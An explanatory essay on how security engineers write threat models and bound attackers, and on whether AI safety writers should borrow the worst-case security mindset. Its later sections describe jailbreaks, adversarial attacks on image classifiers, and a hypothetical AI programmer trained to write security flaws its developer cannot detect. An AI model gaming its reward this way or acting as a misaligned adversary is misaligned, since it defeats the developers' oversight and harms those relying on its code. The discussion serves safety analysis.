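# How security engineers bound attackers, and whether the same compromise is safe for AI

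## What is a threat model?

A threat model is a written statement of what a defender is protecting, which attackers the defence should resist, what those attackers can do, and what the defence takes for granted. Security engineers protect computers, networks and the information on them from people who study a system to find its weakest point and misuse it. No defender has the resources to stop every possible attacker, so the engineers start by writing a threat model.

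*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) is the Internet standards community's official guide to writing about security in RFCs, the numbered documents that define Internet protocols. Under these guidelines, a threat model describes the capabilities that a defender assumes an attacker has, including information, computing power and control over the system. It should identify the threats of concern and explicitly rule others out of scope, because "Nearly every security system is vulnerable to a sufficiently dedicated and resourceful attacker."

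### A clinic and its attackers

An imaginary clinic keeps the records of its 4,000 patients in a database on a server in the back office. Two doctors make home visits with laptops that hold copies of the records. A software company maintains the database program from its own offices. Every evening the practice manager copies the database to a disk, unplugs the disk and locks it in a cupboard.

The security glossary of ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department, defines an *asset* as anything that has value to the organisation. The clinic's main asset is the database, which needs three properties. Diagnoses and home addresses have to stay private (confidentiality), nobody may tamper with a recorded drug allergy or dose (integrity), and a doctor with a patient in the room has to be able to open the record (availability). An attack can destroy one of these properties and leave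 the others intact. Passwords, laptops and backup disks are assets too, mostly because whoever holds them can get at the records.

An *attacker* is a person, group or government that does harm or intends to. *Capability* is what they can do with their skill, tools, money and time. *Intent* is what they want from the attack. *Access* is where they start from. *Helpful Tools* (Shostack, 2014) lists common answers to the question "What's your threat model?", starting with answers that describe access: someone with an ordinary user's access to the machine, someone with an administrator's, and someone who can physically reach the machine or the building. The clinic plans for a criminal, an employee and a thief.

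| Attacker | Capability | Intent | Access at the start | Clinic's main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal using bulk tools | Runs ready-made programs that try known flaws and common passwords on thousands of machines | Money, from whichever victim pays | The Internet only | Prompt software updates, long passwords, offline backups |
| Curious employee | No special skill, but knows the office | To read the file of a neighbour or a celebrity | A valid login | A log of who opened which record, and dismissal for snooping |
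| Laptop thief | Can take out the disk and read it in another computer | To sell the machine, or anything useful on it | The laptop itself | Encryption of the disk |

Both the employee and the thief are realistic. In his 2008 essay *The Security Mindset*, the security technologist Schneier mentions people who tried to look at Britney Spears's medical records and laptops that went missing with millions of unencrypted Social Security numbers on them. He adds that the snoopers would have held back if they had realised they would be caught. The clinic's log likewise deters only an employee who thinks ahead. A firewall, which filters traffic between an internal network and the outside world, would not help here because an insider is already behind it. Rescorla and Korver count insiders among the most serious threats for this reason.

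A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker could use. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts bad procedures, poor management and dependence on particular suppliers as vulnerabilities, as well as faults in software. An *exploit* is the program or technique that turns a vulnerability into a successful attack. The bulk criminal's tools are largely collections of exploits that other people wrote. A *zero-day* is a software flaw that attackers can use before its maker knows of it or has a fix. Installing updates promptly stops most of what the bulk criminal will try, but it doesn't stop an attack that uses a zero-day, because there is no update to install.

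*Risk* combines the likelihood of a harmful event with the amount of harm it would do. NIST splits the likelihood in two: how likely someone is to start the attack, and how likely the attack is to cause harm once he has started it. For human attackers the estimate rests on their intent, their capability and their targeting, meaning whether they have picked out this victim. NIST leaves the formula to each organisation, and the simplest one is to multiply. Suppose the clinic expects to lose one laptop to theft every ten years, and each laptop holds all 4,000 records. If the disks are unencrypted and every thief looks, the expected loss is

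0.1 × 1 × 4,000 = 400 records a year.

Suppose that with encryption the thief gets in only one time in a hundred, because a doctor left the machine unlocked or stuck the password to the lid. The expected loss falls to

0.1 × 0.01 × 4,000 = 4 records a year.

Those 4 are the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after the clinic has put its defences in place. The figure is an average, and the actual loss would be all 4,000 records at once, in about one year out of a thousand. The figures here are invented, and real ones often rest on little more than judgement. NIST cautions that risk assessments are often imprecise and depend on the skill of the people who make them and the quality of their data.

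### The form of a security claim

Is the clinic's database secure? The correct answer to most simple questions of this sort, according to *Threat Models*, a chapter of the book *Thinking Security*, is "it depends", and a threat model sets out what it depends on. In full, a security claim has this form:

*The system is safe against every attack by an attacker of this kind, if these assumptions hold.*

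In symbols, let A be the set of attackers in the threat model, X(a) the set of attacks that an attacker a can mount, H the assumptions, and P the property that the defender wants to preserve. The claim is then:

H ⇒ for every a in A and every x in X(a), P survives x.

The word "every" makes this a worst-case standard inside the boundary. Once the clinic includes the laptop thief in its model, it must consider everything such a thief could do, not only what a typical thief would try. If a thief with ordinary tools could remove the disk and read it, the claim is false, even if nine thieves in ten would wipe the disk and sell the machine. Engineers also use the risk estimate, which takes into account how rare the tenth thief is. The claim about thieves doesn't cover attackers outside the boundary, so it would still be true if a foreign intelligence service were reading the clinic's records every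 night.

In the Internet's threat model, Rescorla and Korver give the attacker nearly complete control of the communications channel but assume that nobody has compromised the computers at either end. The attacker can read any packet, remove or change it without detection, and inject forged packets that seem to come from a trusted machine. A protocol that meets this model therefore holds up against someone who controls every cable between the clinic and its software supplier, but it may do nothing against a much weaker attacker who has planted a program on the receptionist's computer.

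Rescorla and Korver's guidelines require authors to state which attacks are out of scope and why, which in-scope attacks the protocol is vulnerable to, and which it protects against. Authors should then describe the remaining risk to users and operators. The sample text for the old Unix password system shows how modest an honest claim can sound. Logins are secure only so far as passwords are hard to guess or obtain, and the limits on repeated guessing are "effective only to the extent that attackers are impatient." That last condition is an assumption about the attacker's temperament, and the defence fails if the assumption is wrong.

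The clinic's claims assume that the backups are offline and that the software supplier is honest. The practice manager can make the first assumption true and check it by looking in the cupboard. If she leaves the disk plugged in one evening, a criminal who has taken over the server can scramble the backup along with the original, and the clinic can no longer be sure of restoring its records. The supplier's honesty is harder to check. Its technicians log in with full administrator rights, and its updates run on the server without anyone at the clinic reading the code. Assuming that the supplier is honest leaves a dishonest technician out of the model. The clinic also relies just as heavily on the supplier's own defences against an outsider who would send out updates in its name. Rescorla and Korver ask for particular care wherever the compromise of a single system could spread widely. Their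 example is a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity of other computers. A supplier with administrator rights at several hundred clinics is in much the same position.

A breach at the clinic can therefore mean that its claim was false, that an assumption failed, or that the threat model didn't include the attacker. Better disk encryption would be the right response only if the encryption had failed.

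### Why defenders leave attackers out

The clinic leaves foreign intelligence services out of its threat model. A defender can leave out an attacker for quite different reasons, and the risk depends on the reason.

One reason to leave an attacker out of a threat model is that it is unlikely to attack. Anderson, in *Security Engineering*, sorts attackers into government spies, criminals who want money, researchers who look for flaws, and people with personal motives, such as stalkers and bullies. Microsoft, Google and Facebook have to worry about all of them. Most firms and private individuals need to worry about only some, and Anderson treats helping clients work out which as part of the engineer's job. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has a method for setting an organisation's level of preparedness according to the adversary it faces. A spy agency has little use for the blood-pressure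 readings of the clinic's 4,000 patients, so leaving it out adds little to the clinic's residual risk.

That holds only while the estimate of the attacker's interest is right, and such estimates go out of date. NIST uses the term "threat shifting" for when attackers respond to a defence by waiting, spending more, changing their method, or moving to a less protected target. If every other practice in town tightens its security, the clinic may become a more attractive target without having changed anything.

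A threat model may also leave out an attacker because stopping him would cost too much. The US National Research Council, in *High-grade Threats* (1991), considered adversaries who can organise an attack as an industrial enterprise, historically the intelligence arms of governments, and concluded that nobody can build a system with guaranteed immunity to them. Rescorla and Korver similarly call it "extraordinarily difficult" to protect a connection when a computer at one end has been compromised. But an attacker who is expensive to stop may still be quite likely to come, and all the harm he could do is then part of the residual risk that somebody has to accept. Rescorla and Korver note that designers can limit the damage even where they cannot prevent the compromise. The clinic, for example, could keep its most sensitive notes on paper.

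The clinic leaves the intelligence service out of its threat model because the service is unlikely to take an interest and would be too expensive to stop. When both reasons apply, it is easy to overlook which one the exclusion depends on. If a cabinet minister registers as a patient, the service is no longer unlikely to take an interest, but it is still just as expensive to stop, so the threat model stays the same while the clinic's risk is much greater.

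Defenders sometimes reconsider attackers they have excluded. In *Internet Threat Model*, Arkko (2019) reviewed which threats the 2003 guidelines had included and excluded. In *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model*, Arkko and Farrell (2021) suggested that designers often need to protect against end systems that are compromised, malicious, or run for interests that differ from their users'. They conceded that such protection is difficult, but no longer thought the difficulty a sufficient reason to leave these attackers out.

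A threat model can also leave out an attacker because nobody thought of him. Suppose a man whose former wife has moved away to escape him rings the clinic, says he is her husband, and asks which address the appointment letter went to. He needs only a telephone. He fits Anderson's category of people with personal motives, but he is not a criminal with bulk tools, an employee or a thief, so he is not on the clinic's list. Because the clinic never considered him, it never judged him unlikely or too expensive to defend against, and nobody there has estimated the risk he poses, let alone accepted it.

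Schneier's essay describes the habit of mind that finds such people. He writes that good engineers think about how to make things work, while the security mindset involves thinking about how to make them fail. One of his examples comes from a student in a University of Washington course, who collected her car from a dealership's service desk by giving only her last name. She then asked herself how somebody else could steal a car that way. Asking a similar question about the clinic's reception desk would probably have identified the former husband.

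This thinking cannot show that the list is complete. NIST includes incomplete knowledge of attackers, undiscovered vulnerabilities and unrecognised dependencies among the sources of uncertainty in any assessment. Where evidence on sophisticated attackers is thin, it allows organisations to make assumptions ranging from the attack being certain to happen at some point to an event nobody has observed being unlikely. An organisation that makes the second assumption treats an attacker it has never seen, or never imagined, as unlikely, as if someone had assessed the likelihood. On a mailing list of the web-standards body W3C, Jones (2026) called it "demonstrably false" that authors can have the final word on threats when they write a specification. A correspondent suggested keeping the threat model as a registry, so that people could add threats after the original authors had finished.

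People in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems, also disagree about how far a defender may go in leaving attackers out. Some cite computer security as a model of worst-case thinking, and critics answer that security practitioners bound their attackers. *Extreme Security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends building security around the particular opponents a defender is likely to face, and objects that discussions of AI assume a mind with exactly the traits it needs to defeat whatever safeguard is being discussed. On this view, an AI's likely character depends on how developers train it, so anyone who says that a safeguard will certainly fail needs to argue that training would produce the kind of AI that defeats it. The post also concedes that this reasoning is fragile, because it depends on assumptions about when and how very capable AI will arrive,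 and nobody can yet be confident of those. In the terms of the clinic's threat model, the critics want to leave out the perfectly adapted AI as unlikely, and the dispute is over whether anyone knows enough to call it unlikely.

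## What worst-case standard do AI safety writers take from computer security?

Much of the worst-case thinking these critics object to goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of very capable AI. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue he wrote in 2017, a security professional named Coral explains to Amber, a philanthropist, why secure software is so hard to build. Amber thinks security shouldn't need its own methods, because programmers already have to stop their systems from misbehaving. Coral answers with a calculation.

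### Rare failures and stored passwords

Suppose a system takes in one kilobyte per session. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, which allows 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose also that a googol of these, 10¹⁰⁰, make the system do something its designer didn't intend. The chance that a random input is a bad one is

10¹⁰⁰ / 10²⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁻²³⁰⁰.

At a billion random inputs a second, finding a bad one would take 10²²⁹¹ seconds on average, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Ordinary users will never meet the flaw. But an attacker who understands the system can work back from the misbehaviour he wants to an input that causes it, instead of trying inputs at random, so the rarity of bad inputs may hardly slow him down. Coral adds that the argument requires only that some process is selecting for unusual outcomes, even if that process isn't hostile, which is why Yudkowsky thinks it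 carries over to AI.

Coral's main example is the password file. A simple login system stores everyone's password to check what they type. A programmer with what Coral calls "ordinary paranoia" imagines an attacker reading the file, so he encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. Coral asks why he shouldn't use seven keys in seven places. If each hiding place failed one time in ten, independently of the others, an attacker would get all seven keys only once in ten million attempts. But an attacker who finds a way to read the disk directly gets all seven at once, and the code for each extra hiding place could introduce another such flaw.

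Coral's solution is to store only a *one-way hash* of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to turn back into it. At login the computer hashes what the user typed and compares the two values, so someone who steals the file still has nothing they can type in to get access. If the company only hid the file, the system would still depend on nobody reading it. With hashing, it depends instead on the hash being hard to reverse, and outside experts can study a published hash function for years, which they can't do with one company's hiding places.

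Coral would still protect the file, in case somebody had secretly broken the hash. She would also add a *salt*, a random string mixed into each password before hashing, so that an attacker can't use a ready-made table of hashed common passwords. She treats these measures as backups. She thinks the primary defence should be one that "is supposed to just work", and that several weaker defences can't replace it.

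### How absolute is the standard?

Coral says that hashing doesn't make a system absolutely secure. She adds that even people with the security mindset sometimes fail, and that the mindset only gives them a chance of building a system that takes longer than 24 hours to break.

The exercise that closes the dialogue even puts limits on the attacker. Coral tells Amber to write down why she believes a system is safe, as plain facts, and then to ask whether she really believes each one. "Nobody can guess the password" becomes a claim that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, meaning that it is as hard to guess as a random choice among 2⁵⁰ possibilities, and that no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. Coral then breaks down the trillion: the system refuses attempts less than a second apart, and the attacker keeps going for less than a month over fewer than 300,000 simultaneous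 connections. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so he gets at most

300,000 × 2,600,000 = 780 billion guesses.

Since 2⁵⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, an attacker with the full trillion guesses would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of finding a given password. In a threat model, the 300,000 connections are an attacker bound and the 1 in 1,100 chance is a residual risk. Coral demands that the builder state the bound and have grounds for it.

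Yudkowsky applies the same habit to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Someone told him that an AGI was unlikely to gain much power overnight while nobody was watching. He replied that the designers shouldn't have to guess. They could have the system measure its own improvement and, past a set limit, suspend itself until a programmer approves. That would be safe whether the improvement took a year or a millisecond. He grants that the mechanism might fail through some other mistake, but he would rather have that problem than a design that does harm even when it works as intended.

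Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a page on a website about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), distinguishes three kinds of security by the opponent. The first keeps your little brother out of your files, the second keeps out major governments, and the third stops a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, from getting what it wants. With enormous effort, defenders can raise the cost of an attack until a government has to pay someone to break into your house. The page calls security against a superintelligence unobtainable, and adds that anyone who achieved it would find it very hard to know they had.

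The resulting advice is never to face such an opponent. Developers should rely first on an AI that doesn't want to harm anyone, and treat bunkers and monitors as precautions in case that fails. Arbital proposes testing whether the AI would cause harm if it suddenly knew everything and could do anything. If it would, the developers have built the wrong AI, even if it is too weak to do any damage today. The worst-case standard therefore applies mainly to the AI's aims, and much less to the precautions around it.

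Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares returned to the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect AI to combine the difficulties of computer security, space probes and nuclear reactors. From security they take the problem of edge cases. A safeguard that holds in every situation its builders thought to test may still fail when something intelligent searches for one they missed. From space probes they take the difficulty of repairing anything after launch, so a flaw that an ordinary software company would patch within a week might be impossible to correct.

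### Which parts do security practitioners share?

The standard combines three claims, and a person can accept any of them without the others:

- Something that searches for flaws will find ones that ordinary use never reveals.
- Builders should remove the assumptions that safety rests on, where they might otherwise only guard them.
- Builders should not tolerate any known way for the system to fail, however unlikely it looks.

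Practitioners broadly agree that people who search for flaws find them. A security professional who posts as elspood, and who has attacked and defended systems since 2000, wrote *Security Mindset* (2022), a list of lessons for AI alignment. In it, elspood guesses that only a few programs of any complexity could offer a million-dollar reward for flaws and go a year without paying out. Chatbots show a similar pattern. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) describes defenders who patch each "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do what its training taught it to refuse, after attackers have found it. New jailbreaks take few resources to construct, and nobody can guarantee that the latest patch will be the last one needed.

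Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, reports a decade of evidence on the point in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Developers train an image classifier by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its loss L, a measure of how wrong its answers are. An attacker can leave those numbers alone and adjust the picture instead. Given a model f, a picture x and its correct label y, he looks for a small change δ that makes

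L(f(x + δ), y)

as large as possible. In a well-known case, a model that had recognised a tabby cat with 88% confidence labelled the altered picture guacamole with 99% confidence, though people could hardly see the change. Researchers proposed defences in thousands of papers, and Carlini broke one after another. One defence, published at a leading security conference, scored 92% on ordinary pictures. When he ran the authors' own attack, accuracy went up, to around 100% on the sample, which suggested that the attack was pushing the wrong way. He changed one character in the code to reverse its direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. Even the best defences made little progress in the four years after 2020.

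Carlini concludes that imagining an adversary is a good way to estimate the true worst case, because if someone trying to cause a failure can't do it, chance won't either. But he also suspects that his field chose too hard a threat model, with an attacker who has the entire model and can alter any pixel. He advises alignment researchers to choose a problem that doesn't require solving this one first. Although Carlini spent years beating defenders, his advice is close to Arbital's, which is to avoid the contest between attacker and defender.

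Other practitioners worry more about claims of imaginary flaws. *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (lc, 2023) defends the hacker custom of giving no credit for a claimed flaw until someone demonstrates it with a working attack, a "proof of concept". lc argues that warnings carry little risk for the people who make them, since others remember the ones that come true and forget the rest, and that alarm raises security researchers' salaries. Beginners also find many attacks that almost work but fail on some detail, often one that a competent engineer put there.

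lc illustrates this with an imaginary conversation about fingerd, a network program from the 1980s. A critic has heard that the C language lets a program write past the end of the memory set aside for its input. He guesses that an attacker would overwrite the program's code, the developer agrees to make the code read-only, and both are satisfied with a defence against an attack that doesn't work. In another version the developer demands a demonstration. The critic spends eight weeks on it and learns that the danger lies elsewhere: an overlong password can replace the address to which the program jumps next. They can now defend against a real attack, though lc admits that a better attacker would eventually get around this defence as well.

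The custom is hard to apply to dangers that don't exist yet. A commenter on lc's post observed that nobody should want a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence, and suggested the milder rule that people who can't demonstrate a danger should admit they are unsure. Smaller demonstrations can still test parts of the argument, as Carlini's attacks did for image classifiers.

The practitioners' views on removing assumptions are fairly close to Yudkowsky's. lc faults both people in the fingerd story for not making the memory error impossible by changing the language or the compiler (which turns source code into a runnable program). elspood tested the same organisation every year and kept finding the same flaw in its web pages, which let an attacker run his own code in other people's browsers. Each year the organisation had added a filter for the previous year's attack, and elspood got a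 different one through. The correct fix was to encode whatever the page displays so that browsers always treat it as text rather than code.

elspood spent years looking for ways to make whole classes of flaw impossible, and found them for only about 80% of web application vulnerabilities. Many of these methods took abilities away from developers, and elspood doubts that most AI research could accept that. Practitioners remove an assumption when a design without it is practical, and otherwise they write it down. Rescorla and Korver's threat model for the Internet, for example, keeps the assumption that the computers at both ends have not been compromised.

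### Can builders live with known flaws?

Only some practitioners refuse to tolerate any known failure. The OpenBSD project, which builds an unusually secure operating system, treats every crash as a security hole, because a crash shows that the builders were wrong about how their code behaves. Arbital says NASA engineers have the same attitude and would fix a space probe's software if it crashed when seven planets lined up, even though they never expect that to happen. Arbital concedes that fixing such a bug in a word processor might be a poor use of money.

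Yudkowsky makes a similar concession in the sequel to his dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Coral estimates that building a novel system robustly takes at least two more years or 50% more development time, whichever is less, and calls that minimum very optimistic. For software that can't destroy anything important, she says, it is probably better to fix bugs as they show up. When Amber describes a company that plans to send out drones to buy and sell goods, Coral asks whether the drones carry only a little of the company's cash, whether the company could repay every customer after a bad day, and whether paper receipts would expose a problem within 24 hours. The answer to each question is no, but the questions suggest that Coral would accept a flaw if the losses were limited.

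Banks do have such a ceiling. A commenter on the sequel, who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy, wrote that large firms lose money to fraud every year and spend much less on prevention than security experts would like. The losses are a tiny fraction of their costs. A hundredfold increase would put them out of business, but the firms think that unlikely, and the commenter didn't consider their approach a strategic mistake. lc notes that people call the industry's security standards horrific, yet online banking works well almost all the time. Another commenter objected that small holes might grow unexpectedly, and that the firms' lack of concern is weak evidence of safety if they have no incentive to worry.

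Some people on LessWrong have taken the argument further. They argued that people type card numbers into computers full of malicious software, trade cryptocurrencies and live beside nuclear weapons without the disasters that common sense would predict. They suggested that there might be a general reason why insecure domains turn out all right, and that it might apply to AI. Sceptics replied that each domain has its own reasons. For example, banks detect and reverse fraudulent payments, and holders of cryptocurrency keep most of it offline. The sceptics also doubted that the record is so good, citing the nuclear close calls and the roughly hundred billion dollars of pandemic relief that scammers stole.

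The banking case is good evidence that a firm can live with known flaws when it can count its losses, reverse many of them and survive the rest, but it is very weak evidence about a failure that nobody survives. elspood, who is critical of the banks' reasoning, gives the example of the retailer TJX, which suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines. Its share price soon recovered, partly because customers bear much of the harm from such breaches. elspood argues that a misaligned AI would allow no such recovery, and that there would no longer be a share price.

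### Is there an adversary during training?

All of these examples involve an attacker, or at least a hostile user. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argues that training an AI to have good values does not. A security product that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers study it and adapt. A training method that gives an AI acceptable values 99% of the time will keep doing so, because nothing in the training process adapts to defeat it. Pope accepts that users attack models after release and that a misaligned AI would itself be an adversary, but an AI that might exist in the future can't sabotage present research meant to prevent it. He also thinks that nobody could make an AI's values withstand every hostile intelligence, and that the aim should be to avoid creating a hostile one. Yudkowsky shares that aim but thinks it is much harder to achieve.

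If Pope is right, developers can treat misalignment as an ordinary failure rate. They still need a very low one. If a developer trained 100 systems and each had an independent 1% chance of turning out misaligned, the chance of at least one failure would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Pope suggests pushing 99% towards 100% by training several systems and having them check one another. That helps only if the systems fail for different reasons. The seven keys in Coral's example add little because a single flaw can expose them all.

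In an exchange with Pope, one critic said that security differs from ordinary software engineering in whether the system is "thinking back". Training may not think back, the critic said, but the AI it produces does. The critic believes that most choices of training data and objective produce a misaligned AI, so developers need the security mindset when they make those choices. Pope replied that the laws of training are still not adversaries, and that researchers have made great progress in getting systems to generalise as intended. By then the two agreed that a misaligned AI would be an opponent and that the training process is not. They still disagreed about how often training produces a misaligned AI, which is an empirical question that can't be answered from computer security.

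*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* gives a different reply, arguing that a learning process can exploit a false assumption even when there is no enemy. In one of its examples, the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected laboratory populations of insects for low numbers of adults. Some populations bred less, as one might expect, but in others the adults ate more of the eggs and young. Nothing in the experiment was working against Wade, but he had rewarded a result that could be reached in more than one way.

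The post applies this to a developer who trains a highly capable AI programmer, rewarding good performance and penalising any security flaws he finds in its code. Sooner or later the AI writes a program with a flaw he can't detect, he gives it full marks, and the training makes such flaws more likely. This answers Pope's point about adaptation, because the training adapts to the flaws the developer misses, even without any intent. The argument requires that undetectable flaws earn more reward than clean code, or at least no less. A commenter also questioned how much the AI's ability to discover a false assumption matters. A reactor built on a bad assumption can fail without understanding anything, and an AI that noticed one might tell its developers.

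A commenter on Arbital's page found it reasonable to assume that a system built to maximise something will do so very well, but much more speculative to assume that any impressive training run may produce a malicious superintelligence. He also pointed out that researchers must divide limited time between two kinds of problem. Some alignment proposals fail for plain reasons, such as making AI systems a hundred times as expensive to run, while others look troubling only to someone with the security mindset. He preferred to find workable approaches first and apply the stricter standard later, and guessed that this would have been the right order in the early days of cryptography too.

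## How do engineers state how strong an attacker a system resists?

When Coral limits an attacker to a trillion guesses, she is comparing the work an attack needs with the work an attacker can do. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out this comparison in 1975 as the principle of *work factor*. Their example is a password of four letters, which has

26⁴ = 456,976 possible values.

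If there are about 460,000 possible passwords, someone who types one every ten seconds would need about 53 days to try them all. A computer that tries a million a second would finish in less than half a second. The same password might be adequate against the first attacker but would barely slow the second, so a statement of its strength has to include the attacker's resources.

Saltzer and Schroeder took the principle from physical security and thought it fitted computers imperfectly. Many computer protections cannot be defeated by systematic trial, so the attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or find a mistake in the program. They considered it very difficult to estimate how long that would take. Engineers have since developed several scales of attacker strength that deal with this difficulty in different ways.

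### Key length

Encryption scrambles data with a key, a secret number. An attacker who has the scrambled data can try one key after another until readable text comes out. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. Suppose the attacker has a trillion computers and each tries a billion keys a second, which makes 10²¹ guesses a second. To try every 128-bit key he would need

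2¹²⁸ / 10²¹ ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, or about 11 billion years.

On average he would find the right key halfway through. The same computers could try every 80-bit key in 20 minutes.

With a 128-bit key, the designer doesn't have to know who the attacker is, because no criminal or government has anything like a trillion computers. Few other security measures allow such a broad claim. But the calculation assumes that the key is random and that the attacker has no faster method than trying keys one by one. Cryptographers make the second assumption precise in their formal definitions of security.

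### Attack potential

Attackers can defeat a smart card or a firewall in many ways that don't involve guessing. Laboratories test the security of such products under the Common Criteria, an international standard. Evaluators using its testing manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), score an attack on five factors and add up the points. The total is the *attack potential* needed for the attack to succeed.

Suppose the clinic's doctors log in with smart cards, each holding a secret key. While one doctor is on holiday, an expert borrows her card for ten days and works out the key from small changes in the power the card draws. He has design notes that the manufacturer gives to its partners under a non-disclosure agreement. The attack takes him three weeks, including the time spent finding the flaw.

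| Factor | Selected values | The smart card attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4; over six months 19 | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | Restricted design notes | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | Ten days with the card (moderate) | 4 |
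| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 | Power-measuring tools (specialised) | 4 |
| **Total** | | | **21** |

An attack with a total of 0 to 9 points requires Basic attack potential. The next bands are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more). The smart card attack totals 21 points, which puts it in the High band. If evaluators find no easier attack that works, the card resists attackers of Moderate strength. A manufacturer that claimed resistance to attackers of High strength would fail the evaluation.

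The card can therefore pass at the Moderate level with a flaw the evaluators know about. They record it as a *residual vulnerability*, which only a stronger attacker could use. If the design notes later leaked onto the Internet, the knowledge score would fall to 0 and the total to 18, so the unchanged card would no longer resist Moderate attackers.

Common Criteria's worked example is a terminal that accepts a PIN of four to six digits, all different. The evaluator assumes the user picks only four, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 after removing the 14 that run straight up or down, such as 3456. The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong PIN, but resets its count after five minutes. An attacker who stops after five attempts and waits for the reset can make 60 attempts an hour without triggering the lock, and needs about 42 hours on average. Since a layman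 could do this within days without special equipment, the attack scores one point.

The method involves a good deal of judgement. The manual describes its point values as "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators adjust them for different technologies. One factor can also substitute for another, as when an expert finishes in a week what would take a less skilled attacker months. Flaws that are each hard to exploit may be easier to exploit together, so the combination can justify a lower rating than any of them would alone. The table gives no points for motivation because, although the manual accepts that it matters, it is difficult to turn into a probability of attack except at the extremes.

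### Safes and industrial plants

Safes are usually rated by how many minutes they resist attack with particular tools. UL (2009), a US safety-testing organisation, listed classes of burglary-resistant safe from TL-15 up to TXTL-60X6. TL stands for tools, and the number gives the minutes. Higher classes add cutting torches and then explosives, and X6 means testers attack the body as well as the door. According to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, the clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, so a real burglary would take much longer.

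To earn the TL-30X6 rating, a safe must resist attack by UL's engineers for 30 minutes on each side, according to Safe and Vault Store. The engineers study the blueprints first, then attack the safe with drills, saws, grinding points and lock-picking tools. The safe fails if they open the door or cut a hole of six square inches. Giving them the blueprints follows the principle, which Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend for computers, that protection shouldn't depend on the attacker's ignorance of the design.

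A jeweller can compare the 30 minutes with the time the police take to answer an alarm. If they usually arrive in ten minutes, the safe is strong enough against a burglar with those tools. The rating doesn't cover a burglar who brings a cutting torch or already knows the combination.

For industrial plants, the international standards ISA/IEC 62443 describe the attacker in words. They apply to control systems, the computers and other equipment that run things like pumps, valves and power grids. An industry overview, ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, points out that an attack on these systems can kill people or damage the environment. The owner divides the plant into *zones*, groups of equipment with similar security needs, and sets a target level for each zone and for the communication links between them. There are five levels, as PERA's *What are Cyber Security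 Levels (SLs)* sets out. Level 0 requires no protection, and level 1 covers casual or accidental violations. The other three deal with deliberate attackers:

| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

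The documentation for PLCnext, an industrial control platform, gives a plant operator who ignores the rules as an example for level 1, and individuals and companies with general security knowledge as examples for level 2. A chemical plant might set level 2 for its stock-keeping computers and level 4 for the system that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. RAND, a US research organisation, has defined comparable levels for companies that develop AI.

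These levels let an owner discuss attackers with a supplier without estimating the attackers' budgets. But two assessors may disagree about what counts as "moderate" resources. The levels also include motivation, so the right level depends on events outside the plant, just as the clinic's risk would rise if a cabinet minister registered as a patient.

### Attack trees

Someone who wants the jeweller's diamonds could bribe an assistant for the combination instead of drilling. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, described a method for comparing such routes. The engineer writes the attacker's goal at the top, puts the ways of achieving it underneath, and breaks each of those into smaller steps. Where the attacker can choose between alternatives, the cost is that of the cheapest one. Where he needs every step, the cost is their sum:

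cost(alternatives) = the minimum of their costs

cost(required steps) = the sum of their costs

Suppose the goal is to copy the clinic's whole patient database. With invented prices, the tree has four main branches:

| Route | Steps, all of them required | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen laptop | Steal the laptop ($500) and find its 128-bit key | Beyond any budget |
| Zero-day | Buy an exploit ($100,000) and hire someone to use it ($10,000) | $110,000 |
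| Insider | Bribe an employee ($15,000) | $15,000 |
| Software supplier | Copy the supplier's login page ($1,000) and trick a technician into typing his password there ($3,000) | $4,000 |

An attack on the clinic costs $4,000, because that is the cost of the cheapest route. A longer encryption key for the laptops would not change that. Suppose the supplier gives its technicians physical security keys, which they must plug in to log in, and this raises the cost of the fourth route to $50,000. The cost of attacking the clinic would rise only to $15,000, because bribing an employee would then be the cheapest route.

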